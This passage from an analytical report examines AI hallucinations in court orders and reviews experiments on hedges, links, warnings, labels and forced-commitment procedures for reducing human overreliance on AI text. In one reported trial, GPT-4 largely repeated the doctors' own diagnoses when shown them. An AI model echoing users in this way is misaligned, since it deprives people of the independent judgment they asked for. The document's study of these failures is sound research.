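Several cases from the US state of Georgia come closest to the deferring reviewer in the calculation. In many state courts, judges ask one side's lawyer to draft the order they will sign. After a divorce, Nimat Shahid asked a court to reopen the case because she had not received proper notice of it. The court refused in an order that relied on two nonexistent cases. According to the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a lawyer had apparently drafted the order, so the judge's signature seems not to have provided the independent check it should have. In *Shahid v. Esaam*, the appeals court vacated the order, sent the case back for a new hearing and penalised the husband's lawyer (Watkins, 2025).

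The same thing can happen when much more is at stake. Hannah Payne, who was serving a life sentence for murder, asked for a new trial. The prosecutor opposed her request with a brief that cited non-existent cases, then largely wrote the court's order denying it (FindLaw, *Hannah Renee Payne v. The State*). Berman (2026), in *Trial Court's Order Contained Hallucinated Mistake*, reports another Georgia trial court order that a party's lawyer had drafted and that contained a hallucinated error, which the appeals court called "regrettable".

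These orders support the part of premise 4 about review, since a judge read or at least signed them. They provide little evidence about the effect of fluency, because a judge who trusts the lawyers and has many cases might also have signed a clumsy draft.

The fullest record of a correction that didn't work comes from Mississippi. On 20 July 2025 a federal judge, Henry Wingate, temporarily blocked a state law that restricts diversity programmes in schools and colleges. His order named 11 plaintiffs who had never been part of the case, cited declarations by four people who don't appear in the record, and attributed four phrases to the law that aren't in it (Robinson, 2026, *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties*).

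The state's lawyers pointed out errors two days later. Wingate replaced the order with a version that corrected the most obvious errors but still cited a case that doesn't exist. A search of a legal database would have exposed the false citation. A local news outlet, *Mississippi Today*, publicly questioned it the same month.

Wingate later explained that a law clerk had used the AI tool Perplexity on a draft, and that the draft had gone out by mistake. Julien Neals, a judge in New Jersey, made a similar admission about a different case. According to Reuters' *2 federal judges say use of AI led to errors* (2025), neither decision had gone through its office's usual review. The missing reviews help explain the original errors, but they are a weaker excuse for the invented case in the corrected order, because by then everyone involved knew that the text was unreliable.

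Wingate later issued a longer-lasting injunction against the law, and the state appealed. Law360 reports in *5th Circ. Judge Hints Court Order With AI Errors Can't Stand* that one of the appeal judges asked at the hearing whether the court could be confident that made-up citations hadn't swayed the decision. Nobody could have answered that from the documents, because a judge could have written the same injunction whether false evidence had influenced him or he would have blocked the law anyway.

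On 22 October 2026, 15 months after the first order, the appeals court vacated the injunction without ruling on whether the law is constitutional. Arrington (2026) notes in *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate* that the law can be enforced again in the meantime. The court also thought Wingate had misread Supreme Court precedent, so it might have vacated the injunction even if every citation had been real.

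The appeals court ordered the district to assign a different judge instead of sending the case back to Wingate with a list of corrections. Whatever its reasons, reassignment makes sense if a false statement can still influence a judge after it has been corrected, because the new judge never relied on the false material. The foundation could do the same for its applicant by giving the file, without the summary or the note, to an officer who had seen neither. That would work only if the money hadn't already gone to someone else.

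## Changes to wording and interface that aim to reduce the influence

Giving a file to a second officer is slow and expensive. It would be cheaper to change the summary so that the first officer never relies on the false sentence. The summary could mark uncertain claims, link to its sources or carry a warning.

These changes are easy to overrate because anything that makes readers warier will reduce overreliance. The test for each is whether it helps readers tell true statements from false ones.

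### Admitting doubt

*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested hedged wording on 404 people, who each answered eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on four of the eight, and everyone could look things up. For one group, half of the AI's answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". For another, half had an impersonal hedge such as "It's not clear, but it seems".

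| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI never hedged | 88.5% | 67.0% | 21.5 points |
| "I'm not sure" group, plain answers | 92.2% | 56.4% | 35.8 points |
| "I'm not sure" group, hedged answers | 89.2% | 48.0% | 41.2 points |
| Impersonal group, plain answers | 94.8% | 67.2% | 27.6 points |
| Impersonal group, hedged answers | 83.1% | 52.0% | 31.1 points |

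Overall, people in the "I'm not sure" group answered 73% of the questions correctly, compared with 64% in the group whose AI never hedged. General suspicion of the AI can't explain the gain, because the AI was right exactly half the time. People rejecting more of its answers indiscriminately would have lost as many right answers as they avoided wrong ones.

The researchers had placed the hedges at random, so a hedge did not indicate whether the answer was wrong. The benefit must have come from what people did after seeing one. Participants in the "I'm not sure" group reported searching the internet for about 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the plain ones. Hedges placed mostly on wrong answers would presumably have helped more.

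This experiment provides only mixed evidence that "I'm not sure" works better than impersonal phrasing, though people often cite it for that claim. Only the "I'm not sure" group was significantly more accurate than the people who saw no hedges, but the two hedging groups didn't clearly differ in accuracy. Within each group, the impersonal hedge had the larger effect on the answer it was attached to. It cut agreement from 85% to 71%, while "I'm not sure" cut it from 80% to 73%, a drop that could be due to chance.

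"I'm not sure" may have made people doubt the tool, while "It's not clear" may have made them doubt the particular answer. About 21% of the people who saw "I'm not sure" attributed the hedges to the AI's own limitations, compared with 7% of those who saw "It's not clear". The "I'm not sure" group also rejected more of the wrong answers that had no hedge.

A separate group that answered the questions without AI got 74% right, slightly more than the best hedging group. The comparison is unfavorable to AI, because few real tools are wrong half the time as this one was. But it shows that the hedges removed only part of the harm from wrong answers.

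### Links and contradictions

Links give readers a place to check an AI's answer. In a second experiment, reported in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people eight hard factual questions each, with answers from an imaginary AI called Theta. Half the answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, three links, both or neither.

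| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 points |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 points |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 5.2 points |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | 3.0 points |

Discernment starts below zero because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong, so the wrong answers sounded more plausible than the right ones. Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Links made people more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones. Links raised discernment by 16 points when the answer had no explanation and by about eight when it had one.

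The researchers took the links from the AI search engine Perplexity and found that all were real, relevant and mostly accurate. But 189 of the 308 people never opened one. Those who did rejected 37% of the wrong answers, compared with 24% when people didn't open the links and about 20% when there were no links. People who opened a link still accepted most of the wrong answers. They may have glanced at the top of the page and gone back.

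Links might reassure people who don't open them. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) cites evidence that users tend to trust answers with references even when the references are fabricated or irrelevant, and that trust usually falls once someone checks them. Some of Theta's users wrote that just having links made an answer more credible. But their behaviour doesn't clearly support this, since people who ignored the links accepted slightly fewer wrong answers than people who had no links.

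A tool that invents some of its links could do worse than one that provides none. One participant in the 2024 experiment assumed that an answer was right if the title of a link agreed with it. Such a reader would not notice the errors in KPMG's citations, many of which attached an altered title to a real source. Kim and colleagues also cite a finding by Liu and colleagues that popular AI search engines often make statements that their sources don't support. The gain of eight to 16 points therefore shows what links can do when they are sound.

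Three of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One answered "yes" to the question of whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then put Brazil's population at 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million. None of the explanations for right answers contained a contradiction, so in this small sample a contradiction always meant the answer was wrong. People still accepted 70% of the wrong answers with a contradiction, compared with 83% of those without. The researchers hadn't planned the contradictions, and those three questions may differ from the other nine in other ways.

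Kim and colleagues suggest that software could find and highlight contradictions. That would help with errors like Theta's arithmetic or EY's two incompatible figures for loyalty points, but not with the audit sentence, because it contradicts nothing else on the page.

### Marking the doubtful words

Highlighting shows readers which part of an answer to doubt. In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) asked 120 people to use an AI search tool to choose between pairs of cars for a delivery business. The better car was the one with more cargo space for its length. For two of the three groups, the tool marked a measurement in red if the model had given it a probability of 50% or less. One of these groups also saw the more probable measurements in green.

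The tool was reliable in the first two tasks but usually gave a wrong measurement in the third. In that task, 26% of people chose the right car without highlighting, which is worse than the 50% expected from guessing. With red highlighting, 53% chose correctly, and with red and green highlighting, 58% did. Accuracy in the first two tasks was high in all three groups.

The marks worked by prompting a second question, and mostly where one was needed. Among people who had asked the tool to compare both cars at once, this many then asked a useful follow-up:

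| | Second task (tool right) | Third task (tool often wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| No highlighting | 2 of 19 | 2 of 19 |
| Highlighting | 5 of 24 | 15 of 31 |

This is a real gain in discernment, but the researchers created near-ideal conditions. They gave the model the correct measurements for everything except the first question of the third task. Its errors were therefore mostly low-confidence numbers, which appeared in red, and anyone who asked again got the correct answer. A real tool can give a wrong answer with high confidence and may repeat it when asked again.

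A word can also get a low probability because other words would do just as well, even when the fact is not in doubt. A model about to describe the applicant's finances could begin with "weak", "poor" or "inadequate", and each might get a low probability even if the model had been given a real audit report. Spatharioti and colleagues describe a study of code-writing tools in which Vasconcelos and colleagues found that highlighting the code a programmer was likely to edit was more useful than highlighting the code to which the model had assigned a low probability.

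### General warnings

Many chatbots carry a standing notice that they can make mistakes. In *Fakes of Varying Shades*, Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) tested one on 419 people, who rated the accuracy of genuine, slightly false and badly false answers from 1 to 5. About half saw this sentence with every answer: "The responses may contain inaccurate information about people, places, or facts".

| | No warning | Warning |
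|---|---|---|
| Genuine answers | 3.98 | 4.00 |
| Slightly false answers | 3.29 | 3.13 |
| Badly false answers | 2.56 | 2.30 |

The warning lowered belief in false answers without changing belief in true ones, but the effect was small. Even with the warning, people rated slightly false answers above the midpoint of the scale and recognised only 32% of them as inaccurate, up from 25%. They were also just as willing to "like" and share false answers as people who saw no warning. The researchers had also asked everyone to judge accuracy, which put people on their guard in a way that a notice at the bottom of a chat window doesn't.

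In a German experiment in October 2023, researchers showed 508 adults a conversation in which a chatbot called ChatAI answered questions about nanoparticles in sunscreen. Half of the participants first read a warning that the chatbot's data sources were unknown and its information might be of poor quality. The warning had no significant effect on how trustworthy they found the chatbot or how credible they found its answers.

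This result doesn't mean the warning failed, because everything the chatbot wrote about sunscreen was correct, and a warning that lowered its credibility would have made readers less accurate. Nahar and colleagues' warning didn't affect genuine answers either. A different reason for pessimism is that 55% of the participants in the sunscreen experiment failed a question about whether they had been told about the chatbot's data sources, though the result was much the same among those who passed.

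A warning about a specific statement might work better than a general one, but a tool that could identify which statement needs a warning could leave that statement out instead.

### Labels that say an AI wrote the text

Some companies label AI text without commenting on its accuracy. If readers distrust everything with a label, they will also trust true text less. Zhang and colleagues call this the transparency penalty. They cite an experiment by Altay and Gilardi in which labelling headlines as AI-generated made people consider them less accurate, even when the headlines were true or written by a human.

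The researchers in Germany found something similar in a second sunscreen experiment with 1,059 people. Everyone read the same correct information, but some believed it came from ChatAI and others believed it came from a scientist. On a seven-point scale, those who believed it came from the chatbot rated its credibility 4.96, well above the midpoint, while those who believed it came from a scientist rated it 5.38. There was no group without a named source, so the gap may reflect extra respect for scientists as much as suspicion of AI.

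Other results don't fit the idea that labels lower ratings of all content. Zhang and colleagues also cite a trial by Li and Yang in which labels on health content had no significant overall effect. In their own experiment, people rated true text higher with a "Made with AI" banner than without one (6.70 vs. 5.78 out of 10) and false text lower (5.04 vs. 6.28). Taken at face value, these results mean the banner helped people tell true text from false.

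Those figures may not reflect the banner's effect, because the texts with and without it covered different topics. The true text without a banner was about quantum computing, while the true texts with a banner were about silk and matcha tea. For false text it was the other way round. If people find claims about quantum computing harder to believe than claims about tea, the banner would seem to help even if everyone ignored it. The same flaw weakens the finding that unaided readers couldn't tell false text from true, since they were comparing a true text about quantum computing with false ones about silk and tea.

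Valenzuela and Herasimenka (2026), in *A Policy Playbook to Inoculate the Public Against AI Text Falsehoods*, describe a review of 24 randomised trials with more than 33,000 participants. They report that the effects of labels vary widely with design, wording, timing and source, and that a bad label can backfire. Briefly explaining beforehand how AI produces text and errors worked better, lowering the credibility of misinformation by 0.17 to 0.43 standard deviations. Without the matching figure for true content, it is impossible to tell how much of that reduction reflects discernment.

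### A score for the evidence behind a text

A label describes who wrote a text, and Zhang and colleagues propose showing what supports it. Their display, which they call Provenance Density, sits beside the text and reports, for example, that five out of five claims are verified, with a list of sources. Behind it is a score between 0 and 1:

score = (1 − inconsistency) × tanh(total support ÷ 5)

To find the total support, software splits the text into separate claims and searches the web for each. It gives each source a reputation score, which is 1 for government sites, universities, Wikipedia and major news outlets, 0.5 for most others and 0.1 for sites such as Reddit. It multiplies this score by the cube of the share of the claim's capitalised words that appear in the search result. The software adds up these weighted scores for each claim, raises the sum to the power of 1.2 to give extra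 weight to several sources for the same claim, and adds up the claims. The tanh function converts the total to a value between 0 and 1.

To measure inconsistency, the software has the model answer the same question five times and compares every pair of answers. If two of the ten pairs contradict each other, inconsistency is 0.2.

Suppose a text makes five claims, and each has one reputable source that contains every name in the claim. Total support is 5, and tanh(1) is 0.76. With an inconsistency of 0.2, the score is 0.8 × 0.76 = 0.61. If each source contained only half of the names, each would count for 0.5³ = 0.125 before the final steps, and the score would drop to about 0.07.

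The formula adds up support without subtracting anything for claims that have none. If 19 of the 20 statements in the grants officer's summary each had one good source and the invented audit had none, tanh would come to 0.999, the same to three decimal places as if all 20 had one. A count of "19 out of 20" would be more useful, provided that it also showed which statement had no source. The sentence "A 2023 audit found weak controls over restricted funds" contains no capitalised name for the software to match, so it would get no support even if the audit were real.

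To test the display separately from the software, Zhang and colleagues set it by hand, so that true texts always came with a high score and false ones with none. Their 81 participants rated true text 8.08 out of 10 and false text 3.93, a gap of 4.15 points, compared with gaps of 1.66 for the banner and −0.50 for text alone. The mismatch in topics also affects this comparison but is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

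That result shows that people notice and believe the display, but the test came close to telling them the answer and finding that they used it. Whether the display would help in practice depends on how well the software distinguishes true answers from false ones. Zhang and colleagues tested the software on 200 answers from a small OpenAI model, 41 of them false. Its discrimination score, the measure Steyvers and colleagues used for readers, was 0.535, where guessing scores 0.5. With only 41 false answers, the true score could be anywhere from 0.43 to 0.64.

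By a rough calculation, little of the benefit would survive. If a display has only two settings, "verified" and "unverified", a figure of 0.535 means it shows "verified" just seven percentage points more often for true text than for false text. If readers followed it as closely as the participants did, the gap between true and false text would shrink from 4.15 points to about 0.3. Many false texts would carry a "verified" mark, and readers would presumably believe those more than they do now.

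Of the score's two parts, web support alone did no better than guessing (0.47), partly because popular misconceptions have plenty of sources. Inconsistency alone reached 0.60, and 0.92 on questions about recent events, though only three of those answers were false. Checking whether a model gives consistent answers is therefore more promising, but it can't catch an error the model makes every time. The whole process took 17 to 26 seconds per answer, which is slow for a conversation but would hardly matter for a summary that someone reads the next morning.

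The practical benefit of the display is therefore unproved. Better software could change that, and the display would be worth having if it did.

### Three measures side by side

Experiments that test different measures are hard to compare because they use different questions and different people. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, recruited 400 people to test three measures on the same tasks. Each person answered two logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance exam, and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. They answered alone first, then again after seeing advice from GPT-4o. Good and bad advice were about equally common.

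One group saw the advice unchanged. A second saw it with a disclaimer asking them to verify the information. A third saw the improbable words in red or pink. A fourth got the reasoning without the conclusion, so they had to work out what the AI was recommending.

On the logic questions, when the advice differed from people's first answers:

| | Accepted right advice | Accepted wrong advice | Discernment |
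|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged advice | 66% | 56% | 10 points |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 27 points |
| Highlighting | 52% | 38% | 14 points |
| No stated conclusion | 58% | 37% | 21 points |

All three measures reduced overreliance, but highlighting did so mostly by making people reject all advice more often, including good advice. The highlighting was applied to ordinary model output, and nothing ensured that errors were marked in red. The contrast with the car buyers in Spatharioti's study suggests that most of the benefit in that study came from how well the highlighting identified errors.

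Only the disclaimer led to a statistically significant improvement in what the researchers call appropriate reliance, which is the acceptance rate for right advice (first column) divided by the rate for wrong advice (second column). This ratio can mislead because it can rise while discernment, the difference between the two rates, falls. If acceptance of right advice fell from 90% to 40% and acceptance of wrong advice fell from 60% to 20%, the ratio would rise from 1.5 to 2, but discernment would fall from 30 percentage points to 20. In this case, the disclaimer did better on both measures.

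It did not repeat that success with the jars, where none of the measures significantly improved appropriate reliance. Leaving out the conclusion, so that people had to do the last calculation themselves, looked harmful. People counted as following the advice if they moved more than halfway towards it. They followed 80% of helpful advice and 61% of unhelpful advice when it was unchanged, but 45% of each when the conclusion was left out. Having to do a little arithmetic may have made people ignore the advice regardless of its quality, although the drop in the ratio could be chance.

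The disclaimer's one success is weak evidence because Bo and colleagues ran 12 tests of appropriate reliance, comparing each of three measures with the unchanged advice on the logic questions and on three definitions of reliance for the jars. A result like the disclaimer's would arise by chance about one time in 25. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) interprets the experiment as evidence that warnings change awareness more readily than behaviour, which is odd because the disclaimer did change what people did on the logic questions. It is fairer to say that the disclaimer, a single sentence that is easy to add, did at least as well as the two more elaborate measures, and that nobody should expect much from any of the three.

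### Making a check cheaper

These results may differ partly because some measures leave the reader more work than others. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) tested this idea in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. People looked for the way out of a maze with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. In easy mazes, explaining the AI's route made little difference, since people could check the answer without the explanation. In hard mazes, explanations reduced overreliance because following the explained route took less effort than solving the maze. Explanations that were hard to follow lacked this advantage.

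On this account, an explanation helps if it makes checking easier, which would explain why earlier experiments on explanations had conflicting results. An explanation of why a charity's controls are weak gives the officer more to read without making the audit report easier to check, while a link that opens the report at the right paragraph saves her a search. *Is That Clear?* (2026) likewise cites evidence that making verification more worthwhile can reduce overreliance.

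Linking each statement in a summary to its source passage can greatly reduce the cost of checking. In the earlier example, a check cost $30 but was worth only $8 to the officer herself. With links, a check might take a minute and cost $1, so she would have a reason to check even if she cared only about avoiding embarrassment. The invented audit would have no passage to link to, and the missing link would be a warning, as long as the tool couldn't fabricate a link just as easily.

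Making a check easy doesn't always get people to do it. Theta's links took one click, and most people never used them, perhaps because a wrong answer had no consequences for them. When Liao and Sundar offered people a verification button, half skipped it. An office can also require a check, but that changes its procedures rather than the page.

### False alarms, habituation and what users like

Any measure that marks doubtful statements will mark some true ones. Suppose the foundation buys software that flags 80% of false statements and, by mistake, 10% of true ones. That would be far better than Zhang and colleagues' detector. The officer's 30 summaries contain 600 statements, of which 12 are false:

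| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| False statements | about 10 | about 2 |
| True statements | about 59 | about 529 |

Six out of every seven flags are false alarms. The software is still very useful, because she can find most of the errors by checking about 68 statements in under six hours, instead of all 600 in 50 hours. But it works only if she keeps checking. There is roughly a one in five chance that the first ten flags she checks are all false alarms, and by then she may have decided that the software is no good.

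Hospital staff call this problem alarm fatigue. People learn to ignore alarms that are usually false. Bo and colleagues warn that their disclaimer may stop working for the same reason, and suggest showing it only when errors are especially likely or varying where it appears. Their experiment couldn't test this because it took most people only about ten minutes. The other experiments on warnings and hedges were also short, so there is almost no evidence about how well any of these measures works after months of use. The signs aren't encouraging. More than half of the sunscreen readers couldn't correctly answer a question about a notice they might have read minutes earlier, and putting the word "Verify" on every instruction made no difference in Skitka's flight simulator.

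Users may also reject a measure that works. Kim and colleagues found that "I'm not sure" made people more accurate but lowered their wish to use the search engine from 3.25 to 2.91 on a five-point scale. Impersonal hedges did not lower it. One participant complained that the AI was too non-committal to trust. Participants in Bo and colleagues' study rated the advice less helpful under all three measures than when it was unchanged. Whether or not an answer was right, Theta's users rated the reasons given for it at about 5.5 out of 7 when it came with an explanation and below 3 when it came with neither an explanation nor links.

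In an earlier experiment, Spatharioti and colleagues compared AI search with an ordinary search engine. On a question where the AI tended to err, 47% of AI users chose the right car, compared with 93% of search engine users. The AI users still rated their experience higher (4.4 out of 5, compared with 3.1), finished in about half the time, and thought their results were just as reliable.

These changes don't necessarily make a tool less popular. In Spatharioti's study, highlighting more than doubled accuracy on the hard question, while people's ratings fell slightly but not significantly. But a company that chooses features by how much people like them will tend to drop hedges and warnings, for the same reason that human ratings tend to favour confident answers during training.

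An employer can choose differently, because it bears the consequences of wrong decisions as well as paying for the software. The foundation could buy a tool that hedges and flags even if its staff would prefer one that doesn't. It would then have to make sure that an officer with 30 files to get through in one afternoon didn't paste them into a chatbot the officer liked better.

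## Working procedures and rules that put checking before the decision

An office can keep the AI's text as it is but change who reads it, when, and what has to happen before anyone acts on it. The simplest change would be to have the grants officer read the application and write down her own rating before she opens the AI's summary. That gives up much of the time the summary was meant to save, so it is worthwhile only if it prevents a fair number of mistakes.

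### Committing to an answer first

Cognitive forcing functions are steps that make people think before they can go on. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three of them on 199 people in *To Trust or to Think*. Participants looked at photographs of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a lower-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI suggested replacements and gave reasons, but it missed the main source of carbohydrates in a quarter of the meals.

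In one forcing design, people answered alone and could then change their answer after seeing the AI's. In another they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, and in the third they had to click to see it. The results for choosing which ingredient to remove were:

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
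| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs reduced overreliance by 16 points, but when the AI was wrong, people using them still did much worse than people who had no AI. The three designs did not clearly differ, so the experiment doesn't show that committing to an answer first works better than waiting.

Overall accuracy hardly changed, which suggests that forcing also made people reject some good advice. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people were right about 72% of the time if its suggestion appeared at once and about 67% of the time with forcing. If so, forcing raises accuracy by 19 points when the AI is wrong and lowers it by five when the AI is right, so it improves overall accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than about a fifth of the time. The five-point loss is a rough inference and could be chance. An office might also accept that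 loss if following a wrong answer does far more damage than rejecting a right one. Still, the loss is a reason for caution about using forcing with a tool that is wrong 2% of the time.

People found the forcing designs somewhat more complex. They also trusted the AI slightly less and were slightly less keen to use the system, though these differences were not clear. People who trusted or liked a system more tended to do worse when its AI was wrong. Forcing also helped some people more than others. When the AI was wrong, people who enjoy hard thinking got the whole answer right (both the ingredient and its replacement) 11% of the time with forcing and 2% without. For everyone else the figures were 6% and 3%, a difference that could be due to chance.

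Experts who commit to a diagnosis first may then ignore the AI. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's findings alongside the image, and eight recorded their own diagnoses before seeing them. The first group reported 71% of the findings the AI had flagged, and the second reported 65%.

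The radiologists who committed to an answer before seeing the AI's later changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers, or about 5% of those on which they and the AI disagreed. They had apparently anchored on their own first answers instead of the AI's. On findings that experts usually agree about, they were right more often than the other group when the AI was wrong (66% compared with 62%) and less often when it was right (94% compared with 96%). With so few radiologists, these differences are uncertain. Overall accuracy was about the same in both groups, at 90% and 91%, and the AI alone scored 94%.

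Committing first took no extra time in this study. Both groups averaged just over three minutes per image, though people's speeds varied so much that a real difference could have gone undetected. But those who committed first found the AI useful for 17% of images, compared with 36% in the other group, and were more inclined to think that it slowed them down.

### The same question with language models

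*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which 70 US doctors worked through written cases with a version of GPT-4 set up to compare its reasoning with theirs. Doctors who consulted it from the start scored 85%. Those who first answered using ordinary resources, such as Google and medical databases, scored 75%, then 82% after seeing GPT-4's opinion. The difference between 85% and 82% could be due to chance, but on the final diagnosis and next steps, the doctors who started with the AI scored about nine points higher.

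Committing first added about a minute per case, or a minute and a half when the researchers excluded six doctors who hadn't followed the instructions. Nearly everyone in both groups enjoyed using the tool, so the loss of goodwill among the radiologists isn't inevitable. The researchers hadn't planted errors in GPT-4's answers, which scored close to 90% without a doctor. The trial is therefore better evidence of how committing first affects time and goodwill than of how well it protects people from mistakes.

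The trial also showed that an AI asked for a second opinion may repeat the user's own answer. Doctors who committed to their answers first then pasted them into GPT-4 along with the case. GPT-4 had instructions to analyse the case independently before considering those answers. Yet in a sample of these cases, its own list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when it had not seen any answers. An officer is more likely to get an independent second opinion from her tool if she leaves her own rating out of the prompt.

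*Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, a 2026 trial with kidney cases, found that doctors seldom abandoned a correct first answer after seeing the AI's. Doctors with AI help had the right diagnosis among their top three 57.5% of the time, compared with 37.2% for those without it. The figure for GPT-5 alone was 77.1%, so the doctors with AI help left a lot of its good advice unused.

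The benefit of starting without AI may depend on how much time people have. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, gave 393 people seven documents of varying reliability about a polluted water supply and asked them to write an essay on whether a city should accept the polluter's offer. With ten minutes, people who had a chatbot from the start wrote better-argued essays than those who started without one. With 30 minutes, the pattern tended to reverse, and people who had the chatbot from the start remembered less of the documents than people who never had it.

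The researchers did not find the chatbot misrepresenting any document in testing, so the experiment concerns the quality of reasoning, not the acceptance of false claims. It is still relevant to the officer, who has one afternoon for 30 files. If the foundation told her to form her own view of each file first but gave her no more time, her decisions could get worse.

### Prompts to think and imposed delays

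An approach that takes less effort is to let people read the AI's work and then make them answer a question about it. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested this in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* with 214 people, who reviewed an AI's plans for five writing tasks and the drafts based on them. Three of the plans contained an error. Some people had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan, some had to imagine what would happen if a step failed or changed, and some did both. A control group only clicked "Proceed".

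People who answered the question about assumptions missed fewer errors than those who answered the what-if question, but neither group clearly differed from the control group. The experiment therefore doesn't show that either question is better than none, although according to the abstract the question about assumptions "most effectively reduced overreliance". People found the what-if question more helpful, even though those who answered it missed the most errors.

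*AI Watchdog* (2026) cites another disappointing result. When 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence, three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations.

Delay can also make people value an AI's reply more. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) had 240 people use GPT-4o for writing and advice, with a delay of 2, 9 or 20 seconds before each reply. People who waited 9 or 20 seconds rated the replies more thoughtful and useful than those who waited 2 seconds, often because they thought the AI was deliberating during the pause. A wait might give the officer time to think, but it might also convince her that the tool has been thinking. Having her write down her own answer during the wait would probably be safer than showing her a progress bar.

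### Why checks fail in practice

Even people who want to check an AI's claims have trouble doing so. In *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026) watched 16 academic researchers think aloud while using chatbots of their choice for their own work, then interviewed them. Checking sources is part of their job, and nine said outright that they didn't trust language models.

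Six people put off checking until they needed the information for a paper or thesis. Visani Scozzi and colleagues point out that this need may never arise, and that the unchecked information can keep influencing someone's reasoning in the meantime. Researchers who knew a subject noticed small discrepancies and followed them up, while those new to a subject often accepted what they read. One person who had previously received inaccurate quotations checked a quotation, found it accurate and accepted the next two without checking them.

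When the researchers did check, they met several obstacles:

- Some references didn't exist. One researcher asked for sources three times and got invented references in a convincing academic format.
- Links led to missing pages or to the wrong page.
- Real sources had titles that fitted the question but didn't support the claim.
- Searching a document for the chatbot's wording found nothing, because the chatbot had paraphrased it.

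One researcher rejected a paper because the tool had wrongly labelled it a systematic review. Checking whether the paper existed would not have revealed that mistake.

A study of 16 people can't show how common these problems are, and people thinking aloud in front of an observer may check more than usual. But the obstacles suggest that a good procedure needs someone to compare each claim with a particular passage before the text is used, because finding a source with a suitable title isn't enough.

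### Checking a memo claim by claim

Suppose the foundation's tool drafts this memo about an invented charity:

> Harbour Youth Trust runs after-school clubs at six sites. Its income rose 12% to $840,000 in 2024. A 2023 audit found weak controls over restricted funds. The trust manages money poorly, and we recommend rejection.

The memo goes first to a checker, who won't decide the application. The checker, or software, splits the memo into claims that can each be right or wrong independently. The second sentence becomes two claims, because the total could be right and the percentage wrong. The checker then looks for a passage that supports each claim and reads that passage.

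| Claim | Passage | Action |
|---|---|---|
| The trust runs clubs at six sites | Application, page 2: list of six sites | Release |
| Its 2024 income was $840,000 | Accounts, page 4: $840,000 | Release |
| Its income rose 12% | Accounts, page 4: $800,000 in 2023, so a rise of 5% | Correct, then release |
| A 2023 audit found weak controls | None | Hold |
| The trust manages money poorly | None; depends on the audit | Hold |
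| The foundation should reject it | None; depends on the audit | Hold |

The last two rows matter because if only the audit sentence were deleted, the officer would still read that the trust manages money poorly, but without the one detail she could have checked.

Next, the checker asks the trust for any audit reports from 2023. If there was an audit, the checker puts the claim back into the memo with a link to the right page. If there wasn't, the checker deletes the claim and everything that depended on it. Until the trust replies, the officer gets only the two sentences on the six sites and the 5% rise. The checker can add a note that the memo is incomplete, but it shouldn't mention an audit, because that could raise the same suspicion as the original sentence.

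This procedure doesn't depend on how persuasive the prose is, since the person who decides never reads the unsupported claim. But it can't catch omissions. If the trust had really failed an audit and the tool had left that out, every remaining claim could pass. The procedure also delays true statements that lack a source.

Suppose software finds a likely passage for 570 of the 600 statements in the officer's 30 summaries. The checker would need just over seven hours, at half a minute for each of those statements and five minutes for each of the other 30. Checking all 600 by hand would take 50 hours. Seven hours is still a full working day, so an office might apply the procedure only to statements that could change a decision.

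Researchers have tested parts of this procedure. In *FActScore* (2023), Min and colleagues had software split AI-written biographies into single facts and compare each with Wikipedia. The software's estimate of the share of supported facts came within about two percentage points of human checkers' figure. It may still have misjudged individual facts, though, and the researchers used it to grade models, not to protect readers. Holding claims back until someone has checked them is still a proposal, and no trial has shown that it leads to better decisions.

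### Reviewers who start from the sources

The officer's colleague could catch omissions if he worked from the application instead of the memo. The foundation would give him the file and a short list of questions, such as "Has an auditor criticised the applicant in the past three years?" He would write down his answers, and someone would compare them with the memo. The comparison would expose the invented audit in the memo, as well as any real audit he found that the memo had left out.

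There is limited evidence from medical research that fewer errors remain when two people work separately than when one checks the other's work. In a small 2006 pilot study, Buscemi and colleagues compared the two methods for extracting data from published trials so the results could be combined. They found about 22% more errors when one person extracted the data and another verified them than when two people extracted them separately, but separate extraction took considerably longer. The study did not involve reviewing AI text, so applying its result to the foundation is an extrapolation, though a fairly natural one.

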